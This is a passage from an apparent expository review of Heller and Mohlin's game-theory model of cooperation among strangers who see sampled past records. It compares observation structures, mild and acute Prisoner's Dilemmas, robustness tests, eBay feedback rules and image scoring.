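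Longer samples also require committed agents to be rarer. Suppose 1% of the community are coin-tossers and k is 10. Normal agents recognise and punish nearly all of them, so at least 1% of the normal agents' own actions are defections. Some normal agents then show two defections out of ten by chance, and everyone defects on them too, which adds more defections to the record. With these numbers, defection spreads until nearly everyone defects, even if nobody punishes single defections.

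With the values of q in the table, when k is 10, normal agents can keep cooperating most of the time only if coin-tossers make up less than about 0.35% of the community. When k is 5, the limit is about 2%. When k is 2, normal agents cooperate in about 95% of encounters even if 10% of the community are coin-tossers. A community with a noticeable share of committed agents may therefore need a more lenient rule if it shows long records.

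*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) finds a related drawback of long records in a game between one patient seller and a sequence of consumers who each buy once. The seller may be committed to always exerting high effort. Consumers see how often he exerted high or low effort in the last K periods, but not in what order. They get nearly the best possible outcome in every equilibrium if K is below a certain cutoff, but do worse in some equilibria if K is above it.

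With a longer memory, more consumers see each lapse, but each has less reason to punish it. Suppose consumers expect the seller to shirk once every K periods. A consumer who sees one lapse then thinks he will shirk this time with probability about 1/K. If she trusts him whenever this probability is below 40%, she will refuse after seeing one lapse in two periods but not after seeing one in three. The seller can therefore shirk once every three periods without losing her trust, as consumers expect.

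Pei's consumers have no reputations to protect, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Heller and Mohlin's traders. In both models, however, a single lapse in a longer record is weaker evidence of future bad behaviour. Even so, in the experiments that Heller and Mohlin cite, people typically cooperate more when they see more past actions.

### Samples of different sizes

Real traders don't all learn about the same number of a partner's past actions. Heller and Mohlin extend their result to communities where the sample size varies by chance, provided that observers see at least two actions often enough. Normal agents still cooperate when they see no defections and defect when they see two or more. When they see one defection, they all defect if the sample is smaller than a threshold size and all cooperate if it is larger. At the threshold, some defect and others cooperate.

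One defection out of two actions is stronger evidence against a partner than one out of ten, so the observer gains more by defecting in the first case. The later loss R is the same in both cases.

Suppose observers see two actions half the time and ten actions the other half, again with g = 1, l = 3 and a few coin-tossers. About 30% of normal agents who see one defection out of two punish it, which makes R about 1.20. Those who see one defection out of ten would gain only about 1.00 by defecting, so they all forgive it.

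If observers see two actions 10% of the time and ten actions otherwise, punishment based on the two-action samples alone cannot deter cheating. Even if everyone punished one defection out of two, R would be only 0.8, less than the gain of 1 from cheating a cooperator. Some normal agents must therefore also punish one defection out of ten. In equilibrium, everyone who sees one defection out of two responds by defecting, as do about 0.6% of those who see one out of ten.

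Enough partners must see at least two past actions, because a player who always defects can still exploit those who see fewer. Partners who see none of his actions cooperate, and some who see only one may do so too. Always defecting is certain to be unprofitable if fewer than 1/(1 + g) of his partners see fewer than two actions. This limit is one half when g is 1 and about 29% when g is 2.5.

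## Choosing what observers learn about each past encounter

People who see only Bob's actions, however many, can't tell whether he defected to cheat an honest partner or to punish a cheat. To find out, they need to know something about what his partners did. A guild or trading site that keeps records can choose how much of this to reveal. According to Heller and Mohlin, revealing only part of it is best.

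### Four ways to report an encounter

An observation structure determines what an observer learns about each encounter she samples. The table shows what she learns about Bob under four such structures.

| What happened | Actions | Conflicts | Action profiles | Actions against cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Bob cooperated | No conflict | Both cooperated | Both cooperated |
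| Only Bob defected | Bob defected | Conflict | Only Bob defected | Bob defected on a cooperator |
| Only his partner defected | Bob cooperated | Conflict | Only his partner defected | His partner defected |
| Both defected | Bob defected | Conflict | Both defected | His partner defected |

Reports of conflicts suit disputes in which each side blames the other and it would be too hard for an outsider to find out who is right. An action profile is the pair of actions that the two players took. When observers see actions against cooperation, they learn what Bob did if his partner cooperated, and otherwise learn only that his partner defected.

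Every structure except the first produces second-order records, which depend on what a player's past partners did as well as on his own actions, so the same behaviour can lead to different records. Suppose people see three action profiles from a partner's past and defect if at least two are mutual defections. Bob always defects. If everyone has defected on him, his record contains only mutual defections and everyone continues to defect on him. If everyone has cooperated with him, his record contains no mutual defections and he can continue to cheat. There is also a steady state in which partners defect on him half the time. When several outcomes are possible, Heller and Mohlin give a deviator the highest payoff, but they note that using the lowest would not change their results.

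Universal defection is an equilibrium under all four structures. The comparison below concerns full cooperation when observers sample at least two encounters.

### How reports change the incentive to punish

When observers see only actions, Carol later loses the same amount, R, by defecting, whatever Bob does. This is why cooperation fails in offensive games.

Reports of conflicts change this. If Bob defects, the encounter counts as a conflict whatever Carol does, so she can defect on him without making her own record any worse. She suffers the loss R only if he cooperates. If he defects with probability p, her overall benefit from defecting is

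g(1 − p) + lp − R(1 − p) = (g − R)(1 − p) + lp

If R is slightly larger than g, Carol's net gain from defecting is negative when her partner is certain to cooperate and rises to l when her partner is certain to defect. She therefore wants to cooperate with people she trusts and defect against people she distrusts, even if g is larger than l.

Suppose an offensive game has g = 0.6 and l = 0.4, and R is 0.65. When observers see actions, defecting leaves Carol 0.05 worse off against a partner who is certain to cooperate and 0.25 worse off against one who is certain to defect. When they see conflicts, defecting still leaves her 0.05 worse off against the cooperator, but 0.40 better off against the defector.

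The formula also applies when observers see actions against cooperation, because they don't learn what Carol did to a defector. When they see action profiles, it applies only if they don't count mutual defections against her.

### Mild and acute games

Observers also have to punish often enough to deter cheating. Suppose that if Bob cheats a cooperator, one later partner will defect on him with probability x. He gains g now, and each punishment costs him l + 1. The threat deters him if

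x ≥ g/(l + 1)

Mutual cooperation is efficient only if g is below l + 1, so this fraction lies between 0 and 1. Heller and Mohlin call a game mild if the fraction is below one half, or g is below (l + 1)/2, and acute if it is above one half. In an acute game, someone has to punish Bob with probability above one half.

In their examples, each player can give up g to help the other. In the mild game, g is 0.2 and the partner gains 1.2, so a punishment probability of 1/6 is enough. In the acute game, g is 3 and the partner gains 4, so the probability must be at least 3/4. In a 2015 draft of the paper, Heller and Mohlin also interpret the threshold between mild and acute games in terms of concern for others. In an acute game, concern alone keeps a player from cheating a cooperator only if he values the partner's payoff more than half as much as his own.

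Whether a game is mild or acute is a separate matter from whether it is defensive or offensive, so there are four combinations:

| Example | Mild or acute | Defensive or offensive | Required punishment, g/(l + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, l = 3 | Mild | Defensive | 0.25 |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | Mild | Offensive | 0.43 |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | Acute | Defensive | 0.63 |
| g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | Acute | Offensive | 0.85 |

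### When observers see only conflicts

Heller and Mohlin show in Theorem 3 that if observers see conflicts, full cooperation is a perfect equilibrium in mild games but not in acute ones. In mild games, the strategy mix is the same as when observers see defections, except that agents respond to conflicts instead. The share of normal agents who defect when they see exactly one conflict is q.

On average, a conflict on Carol's record leads to kq punishments. For normal agents to be indifferent when they see one conflict, the gain from defecting must equal the expected loss:

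lp + g(1 − p) = (1 − p) · kq · (l + 1)

The factor (1 − p) on the right is there because defecting creates a new conflict only if the partner cooperates. Solving for kq gives

kq = g/(l + 1) + [l/(l + 1)] · p/(1 − p)

so kq must be at least g/(l + 1).

A conflict appears on the victim's record as well as the defector's. If Bob cheats Alice, later observers can't tell which of them defected, so they punish both. Each defection therefore leads to about 2kq further defections, and defections die out only if 2kq is below 1.

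With g = 1 and l = 3, kq must be at least 0.25, so each defection leads to at least 0.5 further defections on average, and this number can stay below 1. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, kq must be at least 0.625, so each defection leads to at least 1.25 more, and defections spread until normal agents defect most of the time. In general, 2kq can stay below 1 only if g/(l + 1) is below one half, and Heller and Mohlin derive the boundary between mild and acute games from this condition.

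In a mild game, the gain and the loss always balance at some value of q for which 2kq is below 1. This is because, as 2kq approaches 1, each defection by a committed agent sets off a long chain of defections by normal agents. Nearly everyone who shows a single conflict is then a normal agent who is about to cooperate, so p approaches zero and the required kq falls towards g/(l + 1).

### Punishments that lead to more punishment

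The argument about acute games has a gap. When a later partner defects on Bob because of his earlier conflict, Bob is usually cooperating, but the encounter still goes on his record as a conflict. More partners then punish him for that one. His original defection therefore costs him more than kq punishments:

kq + (kq)² + (kq)³ + … = kq/(1 − kq)

Heller and Mohlin count the victim's new conflict when they work out how defections spread, but not when they work out what a defector loses. Their definition of a steady state includes both effects, because a player's record has to reflect how partners treat him. Once the repeated punishments are included, Bob is deterred if kq/(1 − kq) is at least g/(l + 1), or

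kq ≥ g/(g + l + 1)

This is below one half whenever g is below l + 1, which holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma considered here. The table compares the minimum number of further defections per defection under the two calculations.

| Game | Heller and Mohlin's calculation | With repeated punishments |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, l = 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
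| g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | 1.70 | 0.92 |

An example suggests that the difference is enough to sustain cooperation in acute games. Let g = 2.5, l = 3 and k = 2, and suppose that a very small number of committed agents defect in 10% of their encounters, whatever they see. Normal agents are indifferent after seeing one conflict when about 19% of them punish it. Each defection then leads to about 0.78 more, so defections die out. A normal agent who defects in 1% of encounters gets slightly less than 1, one who defects in 10% gets about 0.89, and one who always defects gets 0. Normal agents also have the right incentives after seeing no conflicts or two. Full cooperation therefore appears to be an equilibrium in this acute game, contrary to the second half of Theorem 3.

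Even so, reports of conflicts have serious disadvantages in acute games. Innocent people are punished about as much as cheats. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, each defection leads to at least 0.92 more on average, so one defection by a committed agent sets off a chain of a dozen or so before it dies out. Normal agents would keep cooperating most of the time only if committed agents were extremely rare.

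Conflict records can also cause punishment to lead to more punishment. Suppose k is 2 and a committed agent tosses a coin in every encounter to decide whether to cooperate. Half of his encounters are conflicts because he defects, and more become conflicts because others punish him. This makes his record worse, so more people punish him, until almost everyone he meets defects against him. If observers saw only his own actions, half of his record would still show cooperation.

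### When observers see both actions

Observers who see full action profiles can tell victims from cheats. Even so, Heller and Mohlin prove in Theorem 4 that full cooperation is possible only in mild games, and only if the committed agents defect rarely enough.

In the cooperative equilibrium, normal agents cooperate with a partner if all his sampled encounters were mutual cooperation. If exactly one was not, a share q of them defect when he was the only defector in it, and all of them cooperate when only his opponent defected or both players did. If two or more were not, all normal agents defect.

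This protects victims, so Bob's punishments don't lead to further punishments. Deterring him still requires kq to be at least g/(l + 1). Each lone defection (one against a cooperator) leads to about kq further defections. Because kq is below 1 even in acute games, contagion is not the obstacle here.

The obstacle is what observers infer from each kind of record. Suppose committed agents defect rarely, whatever they see. When one of them defects against a cooperator, a few later partners punish him by defecting. He is usually cooperating at the time, so the punishers' records also show lone defections, and other people punish them in turn. On average, one lone defection by a committed agent leads to kq/(1 − kq) lone defections by normal agents. Committed agents therefore commit a share 1 − kq of all lone defections.

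Normal agents almost never defect on each other at the same time, so nearly every mutual defection involves one normal agent and one committed agent. A partner whose record shows a mutual defection is therefore committed with a probability of about one half. The table gives the approximate probability that a partner with each kind of record is committed, assuming that normal agents follow the strategy above and kq is at its minimum.

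| Game | Partner was the only defector | Both defected | Partner was the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, l = 3 | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | 57% | 50% | 24% |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | 38% | 50% | 23% |
| g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | 15% | 50% | 13% |

In the two mild games, a lone defection is the worst of these signs. Normal agents are indifferent between punishing it and cooperating, so they prefer to cooperate with a partner who was observed in a mutual defection or as the victim of a lone defection.

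In the two acute games, deterring defection takes so much punishment that most lone defectors are normal agents who were punishing somebody. A mutual defection is therefore stronger evidence than a lone defection that the partner is committed. Observers who are indifferent about punishing a lone defector strictly prefer to defect against a partner seen in a mutual defection.

This means that a player who punishes a real defector loses far more than she gains. With g = 2.5, l = 3 and k = 2, Carol gains 3 by defecting on a partner who is certain to defect. But on average two later partners see the mutual defection on her record and defect on her, and she loses 4 each time, or 8 in total. If she had cooperated and let the partner cheat her, observers would have seen her as a victim and cooperated with her. She therefore prefers to cooperate with people she expects to defect on her, so nobody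 deters them.

Observers could make punishing defectors relatively more attractive by also defecting on victims. In this example, defecting on someone certain to defect would be worthwhile only if observers defected on victims with a probability of more than 5/8. But two later partners see each victim's record, so every defection would lead to at least 1.25 more on average, and cooperation would collapse. In Heller and Mohlin's general proof, punishing a defector likewise isn't worthwhile if observers defect on victims with a probability below one half, and defections spread if observers do so more often.

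The extra detail can prevent full cooperation even in defensive games. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, the community can sustain full cooperation if people see only each other's past actions, but not if they also see what the partners in those encounters did. Each person does better by using the extra information than by ignoring it, and people then no longer benefit from carrying out the punishments that sustained cooperation.

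### Hiding what people do to defectors

When observers see action profiles, they undermine cooperation in acute games because they are suspicious of players who defected against a defector. Heller and Mohlin's Theorem 5 shows that this problem disappears if observers see only what a player did when his partner cooperated. Full cooperation can then be an equilibrium for every g and l in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is efficient, again provided that the committed agents behave suitably.

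The strategy mix is similar to the one for action profiles. A share q of normal agents defect against someone who defected against a cooperator in one sampled encounter. All normal agents cooperate with someone whose partner defected in one sampled encounter, and all defect against anyone whose sample includes two or more encounters without mutual cooperation.

Carol can now punish a defector without hurting her reputation, because observers see the same report whether she defects or cooperates. Most people with this report were victims, since committed agents seldom defect and mutual defections are much rarer than defections by only one player. Observers cannot tell these victims from the few people who punished a defector.

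The last table shows why this works in every game. Someone who defected on a cooperator is more likely to be committed than someone who was a victim, so observers have more reason to punish the defector. The probabilities of being committed are 75% and 19% with g = 1 and l = 3, but only 15% and 13% with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7. If the committed agents defect 5% of the time, Carol's benefit from defecting differs by only about 0.002 between these two kinds of partner, which real people might not notice.

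Cooperation in this last game also comes with many defections. Each defection leads to about 0.85 more, so every time a committed agent defects on a cooperator, normal agents defect on cooperators nearly six times. Theorem 5 doesn't guarantee a high rate of cooperation in a community where committed agents make up several percent.

The rule can also be harsh on unlucky people. If two different partners cheated Alice and an observer samples both encounters, he defects on her, although she did nothing wrong. Two such encounters hardly ever appear in a sample of a normal agent's past, so a person whose sample contains them is probably committed.

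In their 2015 draft, Heller and Mohlin recommended an even simpler report that shows only whether Bob was the sole defector, so it treats mutual defection the same as mutual cooperation. They argued that a planner could do no better, but if everyone defects on a habitual cheat, his encounters become mutual defections and his record looks clean again. Let g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, and suppose that one in eight normal agents punish a single lone defection while all of them punish two. In the long run, someone who always defects still finds a cooperating partner in about 59% of encounters, so he gets about 1.18, more than the 1 that cooperators get. The three-way report in the published paper avoids this. Every encounter of a habitual cheat shows either that he defected on a cooperator or that his partner defected, so nobody who samples two of his encounters cooperates with him.

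The draft also shows that no observation structure can sustain full cooperation if g > l + 1, in which case mutual cooperation is no longer efficient.

Other research also finds that people sometimes cooperate more when records are less detailed. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* cites work by Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) in which coarse or finite records can be essential for community enforcement. Heller and Mohlin's result is more specific: the information left out has to be about how people treated defectors. If the community hid how people treated cooperators, nobody would have a reason to be honest.

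### Which structure works in which game

The next table gives Heller and Mohlin's answers to whether full cooperation can be a perfect equilibrium when observers sample at least two encounters.

| Game | Actions | Conflicts | Action profiles | Actions against cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and defensive (g = 1, l = 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mild and offensive (g = 0.6, l = 0.4) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
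| Acute and defensive (g = 2.5, l = 3) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Acute and offensive (g = 2.3, l = 1.7) | No | No | No | Yes |

The two "No" entries for conflicts follow from Theorem 3 as published. If repeated punishments count as part of what a defector loses, as they should under Heller and Mohlin's own definitions, both entries probably become "Yes".

With g = 1 and l = 3, the game is both mild and defensive, so all four structures work.

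With g = 0.6 and l = 0.4, reports of actions fail to sustain cooperation because the game is offensive (g > l). The other three structures sustain it because they let players defect against a defector without harming their own reputation, or at least without suffering for it later.

With g = 2.5 and l = 3, people are willing to punish even when it goes on their own record, so reports of each person's actions can sustain cooperation. Adding the partners' actions, so that observers see action profiles, would destroy the cooperative equilibrium because observers would end up punishing the punishers. Removing each person's actions against defectors from these reports would restore it.

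With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, neither reports of actions nor reports of action profiles sustain cooperation, for the reasons just given. According to Heller and Mohlin, only reports of how a player acted against cooperating opponents do.

A record keeper who doesn't know g and l would therefore do best to report actions against cooperation. But someone must establish whether the partner defected before deciding what to show, and a community that can do that could usually publish the full action profile too. Heller and Mohlin present reports of actions against cooperation mainly as a theoretical benchmark, and consider reports of conflicts and action profiles realistic.

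### What trading sites reveal

Honest ratings on a trading site come close to showing actions, as in the eBay example that Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky give.

But ratings may not be honest when both sides can rate each other, because a cheater can answer a complaint with one of his own. An outsider then sees that the two sides are unhappy with each other, but not who is to blame. In the 2015 draft, Heller and Mohlin write that this is why reports of conflicts capture the essence of feedback on eBay and Airbnb.

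*Engineering Trust* uses experiments that draw on feedback patterns from eBay and other platforms to examine what happens when people give feedback in response to the feedback they receive. It finds that this reciprocity distorts reputations and reduces both trust and the efficiency of trade. Changing how feedback flows through the system can make it more accurate and restore some of the lost trust and efficiency.

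In Heller and Mohlin's model, replacing accurate reports of actions with reports of conflicts can make full cooperation possible, as it does when g = 0.6 and l = 0.4. But the model assumes that every conflict gets reported. On a real site, a buyer who fears a bad rating in return may say nothing about being cheated, and the encounter then looks like mutual cooperation.

A site where both sides publish honest grades and comments about each deal comes close to showing action profiles. A reader can see both that a seller refused to deliver and that the buyer had not paid. In an acute game, the theory predicts that such readers would be too suspicious of the seller, because people who get into disputes with cheats are often cheats themselves.

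Some of eBay's rules resemble reports of actions against cooperation. If a buyer doesn't pay in time and the seller cancels the order, eBay removes any negative or neutral feedback about the sale, along with the mark for a cancelled order. According to eBay's *Seller Centre*, the buyer also can't leave feedback once eBay closes an unpaid-item case without payment. The seller can therefore cancel a non-paying buyer's order without damaging his own reputation.

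The match isn't exact, since eBay removes the feedback, while Heller and Mohlin's observers still learn that the partner defected. But removing an encounter is safer than counting it as a good one, because a habitual cheat can't use a removed encounter to improve his record. The encounters that remain visible are those where he cheated honest partners.

eBay can apply this rule because it can check whether a buyer has paid. It is much harder to check whether a seller described a used camera fairly or a buyer damaged it before sending it back. In such disputes, a site may have little choice but to show that there was a conflict.

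## Testing the cooperative outcome against groups, errors and a known starting date

The case for reporting only actions against cooperation depends on who the committed agents are. Under Heller and Mohlin's definition of perfect equilibrium, full cooperation has to survive alongside only one kind of committed agent. A community can't choose its committed agents, so we also need to know whether cooperation would survive alongside other kinds. We need to know, too, whether it survives when several people change strategy together, when records contain errors, and when play starts on a known date.

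### Other kinds of committed agents

An outcome is strictly perfect if it remains an equilibrium outcome whatever the committed agents do, as long as their share is small enough and at least one of their strategies is mixed. Heller and Mohlin adapt this condition from Okada (1981), *On stability of perfect equilibrium points*. Universal defection always meets it. Full cooperation meets it in defensive games when observers see at least two actions, because the share q of normal agents who punish a single defection can adjust to any committed agents. When observers see only one action, full cooperation fails the condition because it requires g ≤ β, and β depends on the committed agents.

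Heller and Mohlin report that full cooperation also passes these tests in mild games when observers see at least two conflicts. It fails them when observers see action profiles or actions against cooperation. With either of these last two kinds of observation, cooperation breaks down if the committed agents defect too often.

This is because people's records now depend partly on how others treat them. Suppose observers see actions against cooperation in two past encounters, with g = 1 and l = 3, and normal agents use the strategy mix from the previous section. The table shows what happens when committed agents ignore records and defect at a fixed rate.

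| How often committed agents defect | How often normal agents defect on them | Committed agents among partners who show one lone defection | Committed agents among partners who show one encounter where the other side defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 67% | 22% |
| 20% | 13% | 44% | 27% |
| 40% | 53% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The strategy mix works only if a lone defection is a worse sign about someone than a defection by their partner. In this example, that is true until committed agents defect in about 30% of their encounters. Above that rate, agents who are indifferent about punishing a lone defector would rather defect on someone whose partner defected, and most such people are innocent victims.

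Once committed agents defect at least half the time, all normal agents defect on them, so every encounter on their records shows only that the partner defected. Anyone who shows a single lone defection must therefore be a normal agent who punished somebody, and he is no more likely to defect than a partner with a clean record. An agent who is indifferent about punishing him is then also indifferent about defecting on a partner with a clean record. Heller and Mohlin give this as the reason cooperation fails, but in a short paragraph rather than a formal proof.

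Their argument seems to apply to reports of conflicts as well. With k = 2, committed agents who toss a coin end up with only conflicts on their records, so nobody who shows exactly one conflict is committed. Heller and Mohlin's proof for conflicts reuses calculations from the case where observers see only actions, in which a player's record doesn't depend on how others treat him.

Reports of actions against cooperation can therefore support cooperation in the widest range of games, but not with the widest range of committed agents. When l = 3 and g is 1 or 2.5, a record keeper who knows nothing about the committed agents would be safer reporting each player's own actions. In offensive games, reporting own actions isn't an option, and cooperation depends on the committed agents defecting rarely enough.

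### Groups that change strategy together

An equilibrium that no single player wants to leave may still be displaced by a small group whose members do well against each other. An evolutionarily stable equilibrium resists such groups, but cooperative belief-free equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits a 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and Price with bringing the idea of evolutionary stability into wide use.

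If newcomers do as well as the existing agents, the test requires the existing agents to earn more against the newcomers than the newcomers earn against each other. Without committed agents, hardly any strategy could pass, because two strategies that differ only in how they treat bad records would earn the same in a community where nobody has one. Heller and Mohlin therefore apply the test with a small share of committed agents, then let that share shrink to zero.

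When k is at least 2, newcomers who always defect earn about 0, both from normal agents and from each other. A group of additional strict or lenient agents is harder to rule out, because both kinds already earn the same in equilibrium. The table gives the payoffs when two normal agents meet, for the example with g = 1, l = 3, k = 2 and 1% coin-tossers.

| | Partner is strict | Partner is lenient |
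|---|---|---|
| Strict agent | 0.895 | 1.005 |
| Lenient agent | 0.980 | 1.000 |

Two strict agents often find a defection on each other's records and punish it, so they do badly together. The existing mix of one sixth strict and five sixths lenient agents averages 0.966 against strict newcomers, who get 0.895 against each other. Against lenient newcomers, the mix averages 1.0008, while the newcomers get 1 against each other. Both groups fail because they earn less than the mix, but the lenient group falls short by only 0.0008.

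The test is simpler if all normal agents randomise after seeing one defection, because no other strategy then does as well, as Heller and Mohlin show. They report that when g and l differ, all their cooperative equilibria pass the test with suitable committed agents.

### A temporary wave of bad reports

A community could also lose cooperation if a false rumour makes many people look like defectors. Normal agents would punish them by defecting, and those real defections would go on record. Heller and Mohlin call an equilibrium robust if this process remains limited after a small disturbance. Formally, there must be a bound proportional to the share ε of committed agents. If normal agents appear to defect less often than this bound, their defection rate must still be below it after they respond to those appearances.

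For the strategy mix in a defensive game, the bound is approximately

ε / (1 − kq)

With k = 2, q = 1/6 and 1% committed agents, it is 1.5%. This community can recover from much larger disturbances. For example, if players see only very recent actions and everyone suddenly appears to defect half the time, normal agents defect in 33% of their encounters, then in 21%, 11%, 6% and 3%.

The same strategy mix is much more fragile with longer samples. Suppose k is 10, q is 2.5% and committed agents are extremely rare. Cooperation recovers if people appear to defect in 1% of past encounters, but collapses if they appear to defect in 2%. At that rate, nearly 2% of samples contain at least two defections, and everyone who sees such a sample defects. Agents who also punish single defections push the defection rate above 2%, so defections keep spreading. The equilibrium still counts as robust, because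 the definition covers only disturbances that are small compared with the share of committed agents.

### Permanent errors

Heller and Mohlin also extend their model to include ongoing errors in records, so that an observer sees each past action wrongly with a small probability. These errors can also represent slips, where a player means to cooperate but defects. The results still require some committed agents because errors don't help predict what a player will do next, though errors may be much more common than committed agents.

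Let η be the probability that a past cooperation looks like a defection. With k = 2 and coin-tossers as the committed agents, a partner who shows one defection will defect with probability

p = ε(1 − 2q) / (4(ε + 2η))

Without errors, this reduces to the earlier formula p = (1 − 2q)/4. The next table combines it with the condition for q when g = 1 and l = 3. The last column shows an agent's net loss from defecting once against a partner with a clean record.

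| False defections compared with coin-tossers | Chance that a partner with one defection defects (p) | Share who punish one defection (q) | Overall loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.33 |
| Equally common (η = ε) | 6.0% | 14.0% | 0.12 |
| Ten times as common (η = 10ε) | 0.9% | 12.7% | 0.02 |
| Errors only | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |

With errors but no committed agents, Takahashi's belief-free strategies can again sustain cooperation, even when g is larger than l. Committed agents are necessary for the two sharpest conclusions, that offensive games end in universal defection and that only one strategy mix sustains full cooperation in defensive games.

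The table also shows that the incentive to cooperate may be weak in practice. If errors are ten times as common as coin-tossers and cooperation is worth 1 per round, a player who cheats an honest partner once loses only 0.02.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) applies a different standard, requiring the prescribed action to be strictly better than the alternative at every possible record. Heller and Mohlin's strategy mix can't meet this standard because normal agents are indifferent after seeing one defection. The GrimK family of strategies can meet it, but only if g is below l/(1 + l). For l = 3 the limit is 0.75, which excludes the running example with g = 1.

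### A known starting date

Heller and Mohlin also test full cooperation in the conventional model introduced earlier, where play starts on a known date. Players discount the future, can use any strategy, and see their partner's last k actions.

In their Theorem 6, full cooperation is impossible if g is larger than l, for the reason given earlier. If g is at most l and k is at least 2, it is possible whenever the discount factor δ satisfies

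δ > l / (l + 1)

For l = 3, δ must be above 0.75. For l = 9, it must be above 0.9.

The strategy resembles the one in the main model, but the timing of a defection now matters. A normal agent who hasn't defected in her last k − 1 rounds responds as follows:

| Partner's last k actions | What she does |
|---|---|
| No defections | Cooperates |
| One defection, in the latest round | Defects with probability q |
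| One defection, in an earlier round | Cooperates |
| Two or more defections | Defects |

If she has defected in her last k − 1 rounds, she cooperates whatever she sees.

Suppose that g = 1, l = 3 and δ = 0.9, and that a partner who defected only in the latest round will defect again with probability 20%. Carol gains 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4 by defecting on him. Her next partner will see a fresh defection and punish it with probability q, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.9 · 4 · q = 3.6q. Later partners will see an older defection and forgive it, so she is indifferent between defecting and cooperating if q is about 0.39. Each defection then leads to about 0.39 further defections on average, so the punishments die out. In general, q can change from round to round because the mix of people with a fresh defection changes.

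If Carol defects, she has to cooperate for a while afterwards. If she defected again, her next partner would see two defections and certainly punish her. She would lose 3.6 and gain at most 3, so she cooperates even with a partner she expects to defect. The limit on δ comes from requiring the loss, δ(l + 1), to be larger than the maximum gain, l.

The limit covers only situations that arise when normal agents follow the strategy. An agent who has wrongly defected several times in a row has less reason to stop, because partners will see at least two defections for some time even if the agent stops. For the strategy to be optimal even then, δ^(k−1) must be above l/(l + 1). With l = 3, δ must be above 0.87 if k is 3 and above 0.97 if k is 10.

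Players in Takahashi's equilibrium are always indifferent, but when l is larger than g, normal agents here are indifferent only when they have cooperated in their last k − 1 rounds and their partner's only visible defection is the partner's latest action.

Uniqueness, the ban on partial cooperation in offensive games, and the proof that full cooperation is strictly perfect are all lost in the conventional model. Heller and Mohlin's proof uses committed agents who are much more likely to defect if they have just defected or have defected at least twice recently, so a single defection is a bad sign only if it is fresh. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that cooperation would fail if committed agents usually defected after at most one recent defection and usually cooperated after two or more. Normal agents would then want to cooperate with a partner who had defected in all of the last k rounds, so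 an agent would do better by always defecting.

### Slightly costly signals before play

Universal defection is also evolutionarily stable and robust, so none of these checks explains why a community would start cooperating. Heller and Mohlin suggest that cooperation might start if players can send a signal before they act. Unlike the reports in Sugaya and Wolitzky's finite communities, this signal contains no information about anyone's past.

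The idea goes back to Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). If everyone defects, a few newcomers can use a signal nobody else uses as a secret handshake, cooperating with each other and defecting on everyone else. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this cooperation is only temporary, because others can copy the handshake and then defect.

In Heller and Mohlin's version, sending the signal lowers a player's payoff by a small amount c, and so does checking whether the partner has sent it. Suppose 1% of the population are newcomers who use the handshake and c is 0.001. They gain 0.01 per round on average by cooperating with each other and lose 0.002 by sending and checking the signal, so they do better than the defectors and spread.

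In an offensive game, cheats who send the signal can then take over. Because sending the signal lowers a player's payoff, defectors who don't send it then replace the cheats. This returns the community to its initial state, so neither cooperation nor defection is stable.

Wiseman and Yilankaya had already studied this cycle in a game without records in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). In their model, cooperation occurs half the time on average as new strategies become extremely rare. In simulations where new strategies appear more often, cooperation can last for long periods. There is more cooperation when the payoff from mutual cooperation is much higher than the payoff from mutual defection and when the gain from cheating is small, although in some cases a higher payoff from cheating increases cooperation. In the version published in 2001,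 they state only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time in the limit.

In a defensive game with k of at least 2, the community can leave the cycle. Some agents keep sending the signal but stop checking for it, because checking lowers their payoff. They judge partners by their records instead, using the strict and lenient strategies. If these agents take over, nobody checks for the signal, so others can stop sending it. The community then has the cooperative equilibrium of the main model, which cheats can't invade. Heller and Mohlin conclude that cooperation is the only stable outcome.

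Heller and Mohlin only sketch this argument, and one step seems to need a stronger assumption than they state. Agents who stop checking for the signal treat committed agents less harshly, which lowers their own payoff by an amount proportional to ε. The saving c has to be larger than this loss, but Heller and Mohlin assume only that c is larger than ε times the small share of newcomers. Cheats who copy the handshake could also arrive before the agents who rely on records, so a community might go through the cycle several times before it settles on cooperation.

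## Comparing the strategy mix with image scoring in evolutionary models

Evolutionary biologists also study why strangers help each other. In their models, strategies spread because the players who use them leave more offspring or attract more imitators, not because anyone works out a best response. The best-known cooperative rule in this literature is image scoring, and Heller and Mohlin present their strategy mix as a new variant of it.

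### The helping game

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, study encounters in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Each player has a score that everyone can see. It starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A strategy is a cut-off score, and a donor helps anyone whose score is at least that high. Heller and Mohlin describe a version that later theorists prefer, in which donors count refusals among the recipient's last k actions.

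In the main simulation, b is 1, c is 0.1, and 100 players have 125 encounters per generation. The cut-offs range from −5, which means helping everyone, to +6, which means helping nobody. After each generation's encounters, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Starting from a random mix, nearly everyone used a cut-off of 0 after 150 generations, and every other strategy had died out after 166. Players with this cut-off help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

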